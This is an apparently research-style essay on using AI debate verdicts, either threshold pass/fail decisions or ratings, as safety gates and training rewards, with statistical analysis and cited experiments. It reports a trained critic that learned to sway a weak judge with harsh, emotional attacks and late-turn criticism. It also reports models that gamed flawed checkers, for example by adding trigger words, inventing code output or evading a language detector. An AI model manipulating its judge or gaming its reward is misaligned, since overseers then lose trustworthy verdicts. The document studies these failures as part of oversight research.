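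This supports breaking a hard judgement into concrete questions, as Alice does when she lists ten ways the deletion could cause damage. It gives weaker support for asking only whether the total risk is below 1%, because a judge may find that question as vague as a rating. The checklist also produces a rating in the end.

### A graded answer to a yes-or-no question

An AI judge can give a graded answer without a rating scale. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a judge that prints "yes" may have given that word a probability of 51% or 99%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the printed verdict as a one-bit version of this probability and uses the full probability as its baseline.

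Ratings lose information in the same way if the company reads only the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases, mainly because it could separate responses that otherwise tied. On a nine-point scale, the model Llama-3.1-8B gave both responses the same most likely score in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the average identified the better response about 69% of the time. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues mathematically that very different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score.

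A longer scale didn't help by itself. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the scale from nine points to 99, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5% if they used the average score, rounded to a whole number, but fell from 84.0% to 81.7% if they used the most likely score. When a judge compared two responses, a simple choice generally worked better than three or five degrees of preference. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 74.2% with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five.

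So if the company wants a choice, it may do best to ask the judge for one and keep the probability the judge assigns to it. But that probability measures confidence, and the company needs a further assumption to turn it into a magnitude.

### Recovering the margin from repeated verdicts

The company can estimate v from yes-or-no verdicts if it knows how much the judge's estimates scatter. Suppose that in each debate the judge's estimate is off by a random amount. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and they are independent from one debate to the next. The judge says "below t" whenever the estimate is below t. Over many debates, the share of yes verdicts will be

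q = Φ((t − v)/σ),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Solving for v gives

v = t − σΦ⁻¹(q).

If σ is 0.5 percentage points and 84% of the verdicts are "below 1%", v is one standard deviation below the threshold, at 0.5%. If only 58% are, v is 0.9%.

| True risk v | Share of yes verdicts, σ = 0.5 points | Share of yes verdicts, σ = 0.1 points | Error-free judge |
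|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9% | 58% | 84% | 100% |
| 1.1% | 42% | 16% | 0% |

A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only which side of 1% the risk is on. When a judge does make mistakes, their frequency shows the company how far the risk is from 1%, because mistakes become more common as the risk approaches that threshold. Far from the threshold, even a judge with large errors reveals little about the distance. If σ is 0.5 percentage points, risks of 0.01% and 0.001% both produce about 98% yes verdicts.

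The table also shows why the company has to know σ. A share of 84% could mean a risk of 0.5% with a judge whose estimates vary widely, or 0.9% with a more precise one. If the company doesn't know σ, it can ask about two thresholds. Suppose 58% of verdicts put the risk below 1% and 88% put it below 1.5%. Those shares place the thresholds 0.2 and 1.2 standard deviations above v, so σ is 0.5 percentage points and v is 0.9%. This works only if the judge's estimates vary equally in debates about both thresholds.

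With σ at 0.5 points and v at 0.5%, the method would need about 100 debates to estimate v to within about 0.15 points with 95% confidence. At ten minutes each, the debates would take the judge about 17 hours, so the company would usually do better to ask for a rating. The method makes more sense if the company already has the repeated verdicts for some other reason.

Errors that recur in every debate would also mislead the company. If a shared mistake makes the risk look 0.4 points lower than it is, the formula's result will be 0.4 points too low. Majority voting helped only a little in *Rating Roulette*, which suggests that AI judges make many errors of this kind.

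Reading the judge's probability of "yes" after a single debate would take much less compute, but that probability may not reflect the margin. Wang and colleagues found that judges became far more certain when they reasoned in writing before answering. On one benchmark, GPT-4o chose between two responses coded as 0 and 1, and the average standard deviation of its answer fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. After a judge writes an argument for "below 1%", it may give "yes" a probability close to 100% whether v is 0.9% or 0.001%. The company would have to repeat at least the reasoning, and probably the debate, to see how much the verdicts vary.

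### Correctness is not a level of risk

None of these experiments had judges compare a known risk with a threshold. Elasky and colleagues could run a program to find out whether a solution was right, but if the company deletes an index and nothing breaks, it still doesn't know whether the risk was 0.9% or 1.1%. The studies of rating scales mostly compare AI scores with human opinions about text, which don't measure risk either.

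A direct test would need cases where the researchers know v. They could plant faults in a test database that occur with a chosen probability, and give the debaters enough evidence to estimate that probability. Some judges would decide whether v is below 1% after a debate on that question, and others would rate v after a debate about its value. The researchers would turn each rating into a pass or a block by comparing it with 1%, then count each group's false passes and false blocks for the same amount of judging time.

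The planted risks would have to include some close to 1% and some far from it. Both groups might do equally well when the risk is 0.01%, because even a poor rating would fall on the correct side of 1%. They might differ only when the risk is 0.8% or 1.2%.

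## What does a pass-or-fail verdict lose as a training reward?

The company may also want to train the agent on its debates, as UK AISI proposes. A single wrong verdict matters less in training than at a gate, because training adds up the effects of thousands of verdicts. But the agent has to learn from the verdicts which of its proposals are better, and a verdict of "below 1%" gives little information about that.

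### How a reward changes a model

Suppose the company asks the agent to speed up the database, and the agent writes several proposals in answer to the same request. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a common way to train on them:

1. The developer samples a group of outputs, here eight proposals.
2. Each output gets a reward, here 1 if it passes a debate and 0 if it fails.
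3. The developer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. A small change to the model makes outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely.

If six proposals pass and two fail, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass counts as +0.58 and each fail as −1.73. If all eight pass, every proposal is exactly average and the model doesn't change, even though the company has paid for eight debates.

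A pass-or-fail reward with a pass rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half of the proposals pass. At a pass rate of 95%, the variance is 0.0475, and 66% of groups of eight proposals are all passes. At 99%, 92% of groups are. Learning also stalls when nearly every proposal fails. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, with a perfect judge, the share of bad outputs shrinks about twelve times more slowly at a pass rate of 95% than at 50%.

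Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for rewards of any kind. It concerns reward variance, which is the variance of the reward across the outputs a model is likely to produce for the same request. The minimum time to raise the average reward by a given amount grows with the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. Even a reward that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train a model very slowly if it gives them all nearly the same score.

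By this measure, pass-or-fail is an excellent reward when the threshold is in the right place. No reward between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of only 0.083, and a pass-or-fail reward has a higher variance than that whenever the pass rate is between about 9% and 91%. But if an agent learns to keep its risks below 1%, its pass rate will leave that range.

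### Unequal passes

Every proposal that passes the 1% threshold earns the same reward, although a deletion with a 0.001% risk is worth about ten times as much to the company as one with a 0.9% risk.

Training can stall when a pass-or-fail reward gives almost every answer the same verdict. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an exact checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. In other runs, the checker also passed wrong answers whose relative error was below a fixed limit. By about step 50 of 500, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass, so almost every answer earned the same reward, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with the exact checker.

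Egashira and colleagues count the near misses as mistakes by the checker. But the checker also correctly judged a threshold question, whether the relative error was below the limit. The models learned to get within the limit and then had little incentive to get any closer.

An imperfect judge may reduce the problem. It wrongly blocks a proposal at 0.9% more often than a much safer one, so the safer proposal gets more reward on average. This effect is small far below the threshold, where nearly every proposal passes.

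The company could also lower the threshold during training. Once nine in ten proposals pass at 1%, it could switch to 0.3% and keep adjusting so that about half pass. It would need a rough idea of how risky the agent's current proposals are, but it could get that from the pass rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Call a proposal good if its risk is below the threshold. If the judge passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, a good proposal earns 0.6 more than a bad one on average. A stricter judge who passes 60% of good proposals and no bad ones produces the same gap. In general, the gap is

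J = pass rate of good outputs − pass rate of bad outputs,

which is also 1 minus the false block rate minus the false pass rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, subtracting the group's average removes the reward that good and bad outputs earn in common, and leaves a signal proportional to J.

Rad and colleagues show that in their model the sign of J determines the outcome of training. If J is positive, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero. Mistakes only slow this down, so training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, bad outputs come to dominate. They also trained a model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the reward. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

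False blocks also slow training in its late stages. When nearly all outputs are good and the judge never blocks a good one, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation magnifies the penalty on a single bad output. If the judge sometimes blocks good outputs, the standard deviation stays larger and the penalty is weaker. In the model, cutting the remaining share of bad outputs tenfold then multiplies the number of training steps by about ten, instead of about three.

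### A judge that got worse while the proposals improved

In July 2026, researchers reported early results from training by debate on competition mathematics. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge assessed it. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In a longer version, the proposer could answer the critic before the critic's final turn.

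The researchers compared these debates with two other kinds of training. One rewarded the proposer for matching the known answer, which they expected to work best. The other had the proposer argue for its solution without a critic, which they expected to work worst. With the weak judge, accuracy rose in every run, and the results for both versions of debate were between those of the other two. When the judge was also Qwen3-30B, all four runs gave similar results, probably because that judge was nearly always right at the start.

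But in the longer debates, after the first 50 training steps, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by calling a complete answer incomplete. It had also learned to agree with the proposer at first and criticize the solution only in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's verdicts got much worse, but the proposer's solutions kept improving.

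The reward gap may explain this. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.5. The critic's attacks then cut these rates to 30% and 5%. If 80% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%, worse than a coin toss. But correct solutions still receive 0.25 more reward than wrong ones on average, so training still pushes the proposer toward correct solutions.

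This explanation is an inference, and the figures in it are invented. The researchers suggested that the proposer still gained by giving its best solution, but they didn't report how much. Their judge also chose among three verdicts, so the reward wasn't strictly pass-or-fail. Each result came from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for the debates than into the prompts for the proposer arguing alone. The proposer also improved without a critic, so part of the gain may have had little to do with the debate.

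If the explanation is right, the company should worry about such a critic. The gap, J, can't be larger than the pass rate of correct solutions, so if the judge comes to reject 90% of them, J is at most 0.1, and a group of eight correct solutions earns eight zeros 43% of the time. The judge would also be useless as a gate, since it would block most of the proposals the company wants. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends auditing the critic and judge before using debate to label rewards. In this case the judge's mistakes multiplied during training, so the company would have to keep repeating the audit.

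Leaving the critic untrained might avoid the problem. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy without a critic and raised it with one. Selecting the most damaging critiques had no measurable benefit over using ordinary ones. The experiment covered only 28 questions, and selecting from a fixed set can't show a critic developing a trick that works on every question, as one did in July.

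### Consistent mistakes

The gap predicts the outcome of training when the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, the model can learn to trigger or avoid that mistake, which changes J.

Egashira and colleagues found that consistent false rejections mostly just delayed training. In an extreme test, their checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic.

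Consistent false passes did more damage. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word, went on reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, invented its output, and ended up with almost no correct answers. The rate of false passes at the start of training didn't predict the damage. When the checker accepted near misses in only one direction instead of both, it gave fewer false passes at first, but the results were worse.

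Using the exact checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stalled, but the runs that collapsed needed it at every other step. The company could similarly mix in some proposals whose risks it already knows from rehearsals.

Accidental flaws in a checker may do less harm than these planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with software tests that were too lenient but still passed correct programs more often than faulty ones. As the theory predicts, training didn't increase the share of faulty programs that passed. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and the overall average hid how concentrated these programs were in certain tasks.

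For these reasons, false passes are the more worrying error in a training reward. This is somewhat encouraging for debate, because in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a useful critic reduced false passes and left false blocks about the same. Blocking unsettled cases by default is also the slower but safer choice, except when the judge rejects every proposal of a certain kind, such as any deletion that involves ten servers. The agent then gets no signal about which of those proposals are good.

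### Experiments with graded rewards

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with several graded rewards and used a large reward model as the "true" reward to measure how much its outputs improved. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of outputs correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.111. The others ranked 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630, and produced faster improvement. After one pass through the training data, improvement correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. But with longer training, the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and could make the outputs worse.

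None of these rewards was pass-or-fail, but the experiment shows that a graded reward can have the same weakness as a threshold that nearly everything passes.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) directly compared graded and pass-or-fail rewards in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The graded reward was a model's score for each answer, and the pass-or-fail reward came from a rule that compared the answer with a known solution. They first measured how well various checkers, including the graded score with different cut-offs, sorted 750 answers.

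| Checker | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Gap J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score, cut-off 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Graded score, cut-off 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Graded score, cut-off 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| Graded score, cut-off 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |
| Strictest rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |

Raising the cut-off from 1 to 7 removes more than half of the false passes but adds false blocks, so J hardly changes. The higher cut-offs are probably still safer for training, because false passes were much worse than false blocks in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

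After training, the model scored 57.1 on hard-to-check problems with the pass-or-fail rule, 54.6 with the graded score, and 66.3 with a combination of the two. The combination uses the rule to decide whether an answer passes, then uses the graded score to move each pass slightly above or below 1 and each fail slightly above or below 0. A failing answer still scores below a passing one, but the model can learn from differences in reward even when all eight answers in a group pass. The method also gives more weight to problems on which the graded scores vary most, so these adjustments may not account for the whole gain.

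This suggests a compromise that would take the company fairly little effort. A threshold debate could decide whether a proposal passes, and a rough rating could rank the proposals that pass. Errors in the rating would then matter much less than if the rating were the whole reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) argues for a pass-or-fail reward in a different setting, reducing factual errors. A response earns 1 if the documents retrieved by a search support everything in it, and 0 otherwise. According to the paper, this signal is less noisy than a continuous score and saves the developer the work of designing one.

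Arcadia Alignment chose graded scores for its debates because it needed to rank 50 solutions, and repeated pass-or-fail verdicts leave many of them tied. A solution that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five of five trials, which ties it with one that always passes. Each graded score was the judge's probability that the solution was correct, so it measured confidence. No experiment so far seems to have rewarded a model through debates about a magnitude such as risk.

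### Drawing the threshold at random

The company can get a graded reward from yes-or-no debates by varying the threshold. Suppose each output has a quality score v between 0 and 1, where higher is better. For each output, the company draws a threshold t uniformly at random from the same range and holds one debate on whether v exceeds t. An output with v = 0.7 passes whenever t is below 0.7, which happens 70% of the time. Its average reward therefore equals its quality score, even though nobody has rated it. Any single reward is still 0 or 1, with a variance of v(1 − v), or 0.21 here.

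Agrawal and Goyal (2011) used the same idea in a proof in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*. They studied a gambler who has to learn which arm of a slot machine pays best. Their algorithm was designed for payouts of 0 or 1, so to handle a payout of 0.7, they toss a coin that comes up 1 with probability 0.7 and give the algorithm the result. This keeps the average payout of each arm the same, so their guarantee for payouts of 0 or 1 still holds. They need to know the payout to toss the coin, but a debate at a random threshold passes with probability v even though the company doesn't know v.

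For risks, the range of t needs some thought. If t could be anything from 0 to 100%, risks of 0.9% and 0.001% would earn 0.991 and 0.99999 on average, which is hardly a difference. Suppose the company draws t evenly between 0 and 1% instead, and passes a proposal when v is below t. The average reward is then

1 − 100v

for any risk up to 1%, and 0 above that. This is exactly what allowing the deletion is worth to the company. A risk of 0.9% earns 0.1 on average, and a risk of 0.001% earns 0.999.

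The average reward is always the probability that t is greater than v, so it depends on the distribution of t. If the company wants to reward each tenfold reduction in risk equally, it can draw t evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001% to 100%. Risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1% then earn 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever distribution it uses, the company has to draw t after the agent submits its proposal, because otherwise the agent could aim for a risk just below the threshold.

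### What random thresholds cost

The rewards are very noisy. The company would need about 81 debates to measure the quality of an output with v = 0.7 to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. But training doesn't require a precise figure for each output, because the noise averages out over many proposals. If debates cost much more than proposals, the company gains more from debating a new proposal than from debating an old one again. The researchers estimate that 100 steps of the July 2026 training, or about 51,000 debates, cost around $250.

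Noise also inflates the reward's variance, so the variance overstates how much the reward distinguishes between proposals. Suppose half of the agent's proposals have a risk of 0.1% and half have a risk of 0.2%. At a fixed threshold of 1%, they all pass and the variance is 0. If the threshold t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1%, the variance is 0.1275, but only 0.0025 of that comes from the difference between the proposals. The other 98% comes from the random draw of t. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing reward variance with noise in the estimated direction of learning, and a random threshold adds a lot of that noise.

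The company can reduce this noise by using the same t for the whole group. If one proposal has a risk of 0.1% and another 0.2%, separate draws give the safer one the higher reward 18% of the time and the riskier one the higher reward 8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. With a shared draw and a perfect judge, the safer one gets the higher reward 10% of the time and the riskier one never does. The safer one's average advantage is the same in both cases. But with a shared draw, the agent learns nothing from a group unless t lands between two of its risks. If the group's eight risks range from 0.1% to 0.3%, t does so in only one group in five.

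Some debates will have thresholds very close to v. If v is 0.5%, one threshold in five will fall within 0.1 percentage points of it. With t at 0.6%, the company would need about 35,000 rehearsals for an 80% chance of showing that v is below t. Training doesn't require that precision, because errors in the judge's estimate can cancel out. Suppose the judge's estimate of v is off by a random amount e. The proposal then passes when v + e is below t. As long as v + e stays within the range of t, the average reward is 1 − 100(v + the average of e), so errors that average zero don't change it. An error that is the same for every proposal in the group also cancels when the company subtracts the group's average reward.

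Errors that differ between proposals don't cancel. In the protocols that limit how sensitive an argument can be, Alice loses when the margin is too small for her argument. If two proposals have the same risk, but she needs a margin of 0.1 points to defend the first and 0.4 points to defend the second, the second gets 0.3 less reward on average. The agent would therefore learn to make proposals easy to defend, and not only to reduce risk, though the company might welcome that.

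The remaining drawback is that the debate may not settle whether tonight's deletion can go ahead. If t is 0.37% and the verdict is "below", the risk is also below 1% and the company can proceed. If the verdict is "above", the risk could be 0.5% or 5%, so the company has to hold another debate at 1%. With v at 0.5% and t drawn between 0 and 1%, this happens in half of the debates. The extra debates add little work if the agent writes eight proposals for training and the company carries out only one of them. They add much more if, as UK AISI proposes, the company debates every action the agent takes and wants each debate to serve as both a check and a reward.

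## Can threshold verdicts choose between candidate actions?

Threshold verdicts alone can't choose between several proposals that all pass. But if the agent can keep writing new proposals, the company can check them one at a time and carry out the first that passes. With the right threshold, this works as well as picking the best proposal from a large group.

Suppose the judge never makes a mistake and each proposal has a quality between 0 and 1, where higher is better and every value is equally likely.

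| Rule | Debates | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first proposal above 0.5 | 2 on average | 0.75 |
| Hold a knockout among 16 proposals | 15 | 0.94 |
| Sort all 16 proposals | at least 45 | 0.94 |
| Take the first proposal above 0.9 | 10 on average | 0.95 |

Half of all proposals are above 0.5, so the company waits for two proposals on average, and the quality of the one it accepts is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. In the knockout, each pairwise debate removes one proposal, and the best of n proposals has an average quality of n/(n + 1). Sorting takes longer because 16 proposals have about 21 trillion possible orders, and 44 yes-or-no answers are not enough because they can distinguish only about 18 trillion. The full order is useful only if the company also wants to know which proposals came second and third.

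The threshold of 0.9 gives a slightly better result than the knockout and takes fewer debates, because the company stops as soon as it finds a very good proposal. In the knockout, it keeps debating even if the first proposal was the best. The drawback of the threshold is that the number of debates varies, and 19% of the time the first 16 proposals all fail.

### The best level for a search

Economists worked out the best stopping rule for this kind of search decades ago. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher who pays to open boxes with unknown rewards and may keep only one. If the boxes are all alike, the searcher should stop at the first reward above a fixed level, called the reservation price. Weitzman treats this rule as well known and cites Lippman and McCall, among others.

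To find the level, let c be the cost of one more proposal and its debate, in the same units as quality. Suppose the company already has a proposal of quality r. A new proposal of quality x improves on it by x − r if x is higher, and otherwise adds nothing. The average improvement is the integral of x − r from r to 1, which is (1 − r)²/2. The company should continue as long as this is greater than c, so the best level satisfies

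(1 − r)²/2 = c, or r = 1 − √(2c).

If c is 0.005, the level is 0.9. If c is 0.125, it is 0.5.

The chosen proposal has an average quality of (1 + r)/2, and the search costs c/(1 − r) on average. At the best level of r, that cost equals (1 − r)/2, so the company nets exactly r on average. With c at 0.005, it nets 0.90, while the best knockout at the same prices has 13 proposals and nets about 0.86. Even a perfect rating of every proposal wouldn't help, because no rule does better when the supply of proposals is unlimited and the company knows how their quality varies.

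The acceptable level t is where acting becomes better than doing nothing, while r is where acting now becomes better than waiting for another proposal. Small errors in r reduce the net value only slightly. With c at 0.005, setting r to either 0.8 or 0.95 nets 0.875. But an r of 0.5 nets only 0.74, and an r of 0.99 nets 0.495 because the company has to pay for 100 proposals on average.

Weitzman's main result covers boxes that differ. In his example, an organisation can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, but otherwise saves nothing. Leaving out Weitzman's interest rate, alpha is worth 62.5 on average and omega 28. But the reservation prices are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, so the organisation should try omega first and develop alpha only if omega fails. This earns 78 on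 average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. Similarly, a company with one reliable agent and one that is usually poor but occasionally brilliant may do best to debate the second agent's proposals first.

### When the company can't keep drawing

The rule changes if the company has only 16 proposals and can't get more. Weitzman's searcher can then go back to the best box opened so far, which requires knowing what was in each box. After a series of failures at 0.9, the company knows only that each of those proposals is below 0.9, so it can't tell which one to go back to.

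It can partly make up for this by lowering the threshold as the proposals run out. If it stops at the first proposal that passes, the best thresholds start at about 0.90 for the first proposal and fall to 0.5 for the fifteenth, and it accepts the last proposal without a debate. This takes about 7 debates on average and yields a quality of 0.90, while the knockout takes 15 debates and yields 0.94. The company may still prefer the threshold method if debates are expensive.

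The company may also not know how good the agent's proposals tend to be. If none is ever better than 0.8, a search with a threshold of 0.9 never ends. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, ran into this problem when they applied Weitzman's rule to language models. They used a reward model to score each answer, and typical scores varied so much between prompts that no single threshold suited them all. Their method estimates the range of scores for each prompt from the first few answers, then keeps adjusting the threshold. It matched the quality of picking the best from a fixed number of answers while using 15% to 35% fewer.

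That method needs a score for every answer. A company with only verdicts could draw thresholds at random between r and 1. The share of proposals that pass, multiplied by 1 − r, equals the average improvement from one more proposal, which the company then compares with c. In the example, r is 0.9 and 5% of proposals pass, so the average improvement is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. But measuring a 5% pass rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 debates, so this makes sense only for a company that handles many similar requests.

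Expensive proposals lower the threshold but don't change the form of the rule. If writing a proposal costs 0.1 and debating it costs 0.005, the best threshold is 0.54, and the company looks at about two proposals. Weitzman lists other complications that his model leaves out, including deadlines, searching several boxes at once, and learning about one box from another.

### When the judge is sometimes wrong

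Now suppose the judge gets each debate right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Only one proposal in ten is above 0.9, so most passes at that threshold are false. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* analyses choosing at random among the candidates that a verifier accepts. Its formulas imply that if a share p of candidates is good, and the judge passes a share g of the good ones and b of the bad ones, the share of passes that are good is

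gp/(gp + b(1 − p)).

With g at 80% and b at 20%, this is 80% for a threshold of 0.5 but only 31% for a threshold of 0.9.

| Rule, with a judge who is right 80% of the time | Average debates | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| First to pass at 0.5 | 2 | 0.65 |
| First to pass at 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.60 |
| Knockout among 16 | 15 | 0.84 |
| First to pass three debates in a row at 0.8 | 13.6 | 0.87 |

With one debate per proposal, the stricter threshold now gives a worse choice than the lenient one. The company does much better if it requires each proposal to pass three debates, because the extra debates go mostly to promising proposals. Two-thirds fail their first debate and need no further debates.

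The advantage over the knockout is small and depends on the judge's mistakes being independent. The example also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on close cases and obvious ones. A real judge would probably pass fewer hopeless proposals, which would help the strict threshold, and make fewer mistakes in uneven pairwise debates, which would help the knockout.

### How many debates each goal needs

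Statisticians have studied how to divide noisy measurements among candidates, treating it as a version of a gambler's problem of choosing which slot machines to play. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare finding the best candidates to a contest and finding every candidate above a threshold to an exam. The company often needs less than either, since it wants only one proposal that is good enough.

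Suppose each measurement of a proposal equals its true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Let vᵢ be the quality of proposal i and t the threshold. In the exam, the difficulty is

H = Σ 1/(vᵢ − t)²,

where the sum covers all the proposals. Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of putting any proposal on the wrong side shrinks roughly as e^(−T/H) after T measurements, so the number needed grows in proportion to H. For the contest, the sum is instead over 1/(v_best − vᵢ)² for every proposal except the best.

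To find one good proposal, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, show that the cost is roughly

(n/m) × 1/Δ²

if m of the n proposals are above the threshold by Δ. The company has to look at about n/m proposals to meet a good one, and each needs about 1/Δ² measurements.

The next table shows the results of these formulas for two groups of 100 proposals, with a threshold of 0.5. In the first group, 90 proposals have a quality of 0.4, nine have 0.6 and one has 0.61. In the second, 99 have a quality of 0.49 and one has 0.9.

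| Goal | Several good proposals | One outstanding proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Find one above 0.5 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Classify all 100 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Find the best | 92,000 | 600 |

These figures are useful for comparing the goals but not for setting a budget, because they leave out constants and logarithms. The constants in the two bounds that Locatelli and colleagues prove for the exam differ by a factor of almost 200.

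In the first group, finding one good proposal takes by far the least work. Finding the best takes 92 times as much, and nearly all of that work goes into distinguishing 0.61 from 0.60, a difference the company would hardly notice. In the second group, the best proposal stands out, so finding it is as easy as finding one above the threshold. Classifying every proposal takes a lot of work because 99 of them lie just below 0.5. The company doesn't need a verdict on each of them if it will carry out only one.

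A threshold also makes it easier to know when to stop. To prove that a proposal is close to the best, the company must examine all the others, because any of them might be much better. It can prove that a proposal is above 0.5 from evidence about that proposal alone. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested how many votes it takes to prove that a choice is close to the best, using a simulation based on a *New Yorker* caption contest in which readers had voted on whether each of 9,061 captions was funny. A standard algorithm needed several million votes to prove that its choice was within 0.32 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own algorithm started choosing good captions far sooner, but it doesn't prove that they are good.

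### Choosing the judge's mistakes

When a company picks the proposal with the highest rating, it tends to pick one that the judge has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this problem the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the true quality of proposals follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. The highest of 16 ratings averages 0.75, but the true quality of that proposal averages 0.625. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the difference. If the judge's errors are independent, it is

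(1 − h)σk,

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and k is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 16 proposals k is 1.77, so the difference is 0.5 × 0.141 × 1.77, or 0.125.

Picking the highest-rated proposal is still a good choice. If the company instead took the first proposal that the same judge put above 0.5, the average real quality would be 0.556, about 0.07 lower. The company will be disappointed if it expected 0.75, but the error matters more if it relies on the number itself, for example to promise a customer a certain speed.

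A strict threshold has the same weakness. The judge puts about one in 16 proposals above 0.72. If the company takes the first one that passes, its true quality averages 0.64. That is slightly better than choosing the highest-rated of 16 proposals, but only about 15% of the proposals that pass are really above 0.72.

When some ratings are less accurate than others, the highest-rated proposal can be a bad choice. Suppose one proposal has a well-established quality of 0.6, while 15 obscure ones have a true quality of 0.4 and rating errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. At least one of the 15 gets a rating above 0.6 about 93% of the time, and the company then chooses a worse proposal. To avoid this, it would have to discount ratings that are based on little evidence.

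Hu and Tang measured overrating in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher.

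Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not give better final results than keeping whichever version scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the estimated gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The company could similarly debate its chosen proposal again with new evidence before relying on its rating.

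### Risk first, then quality

The company can also combine the two kinds of debate. It first holds a threshold debate on each proposal's risk, then a knockout on quality among those that pass. If five of eight proposals pass, this takes 8 + 4 = 12 debates.

The second stage has some support from experiments without debate. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers separately from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Choosing the top-scored answer out of four captured 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. On a separate set of pairs, asking directly which answer was better raised this share from 21% to 61%. That set included 500 very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent when the model had to choose among four answers on a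 limited budget.

The combination works well when risk and quality are unrelated, or when every risk that passes is negligible, but it can fail badly when the better proposals are also riskier. Suppose serious damage has a value of −99 and each proposal has its own benefit B. Allowing a proposal is then worth B − v(B + 99) on average.

| Proposal | Benefit B | Risk v | Verdict at 1% | Value of allowing it |
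|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.05% | pass | 0.95 |
| Fast | 1.2 | 0.9% | pass | 0.30 |
| Ambitious | 10 | 2% | fail | 7.82 |

The knockout picks the fast proposal over the cautious one because the debaters argue only about its benefit, and the company loses 0.65. The first stage has already removed the ambitious proposal, which is worth more than the other two combined. Its benefit is so large that its break-even risk is about 9%, not 1%.

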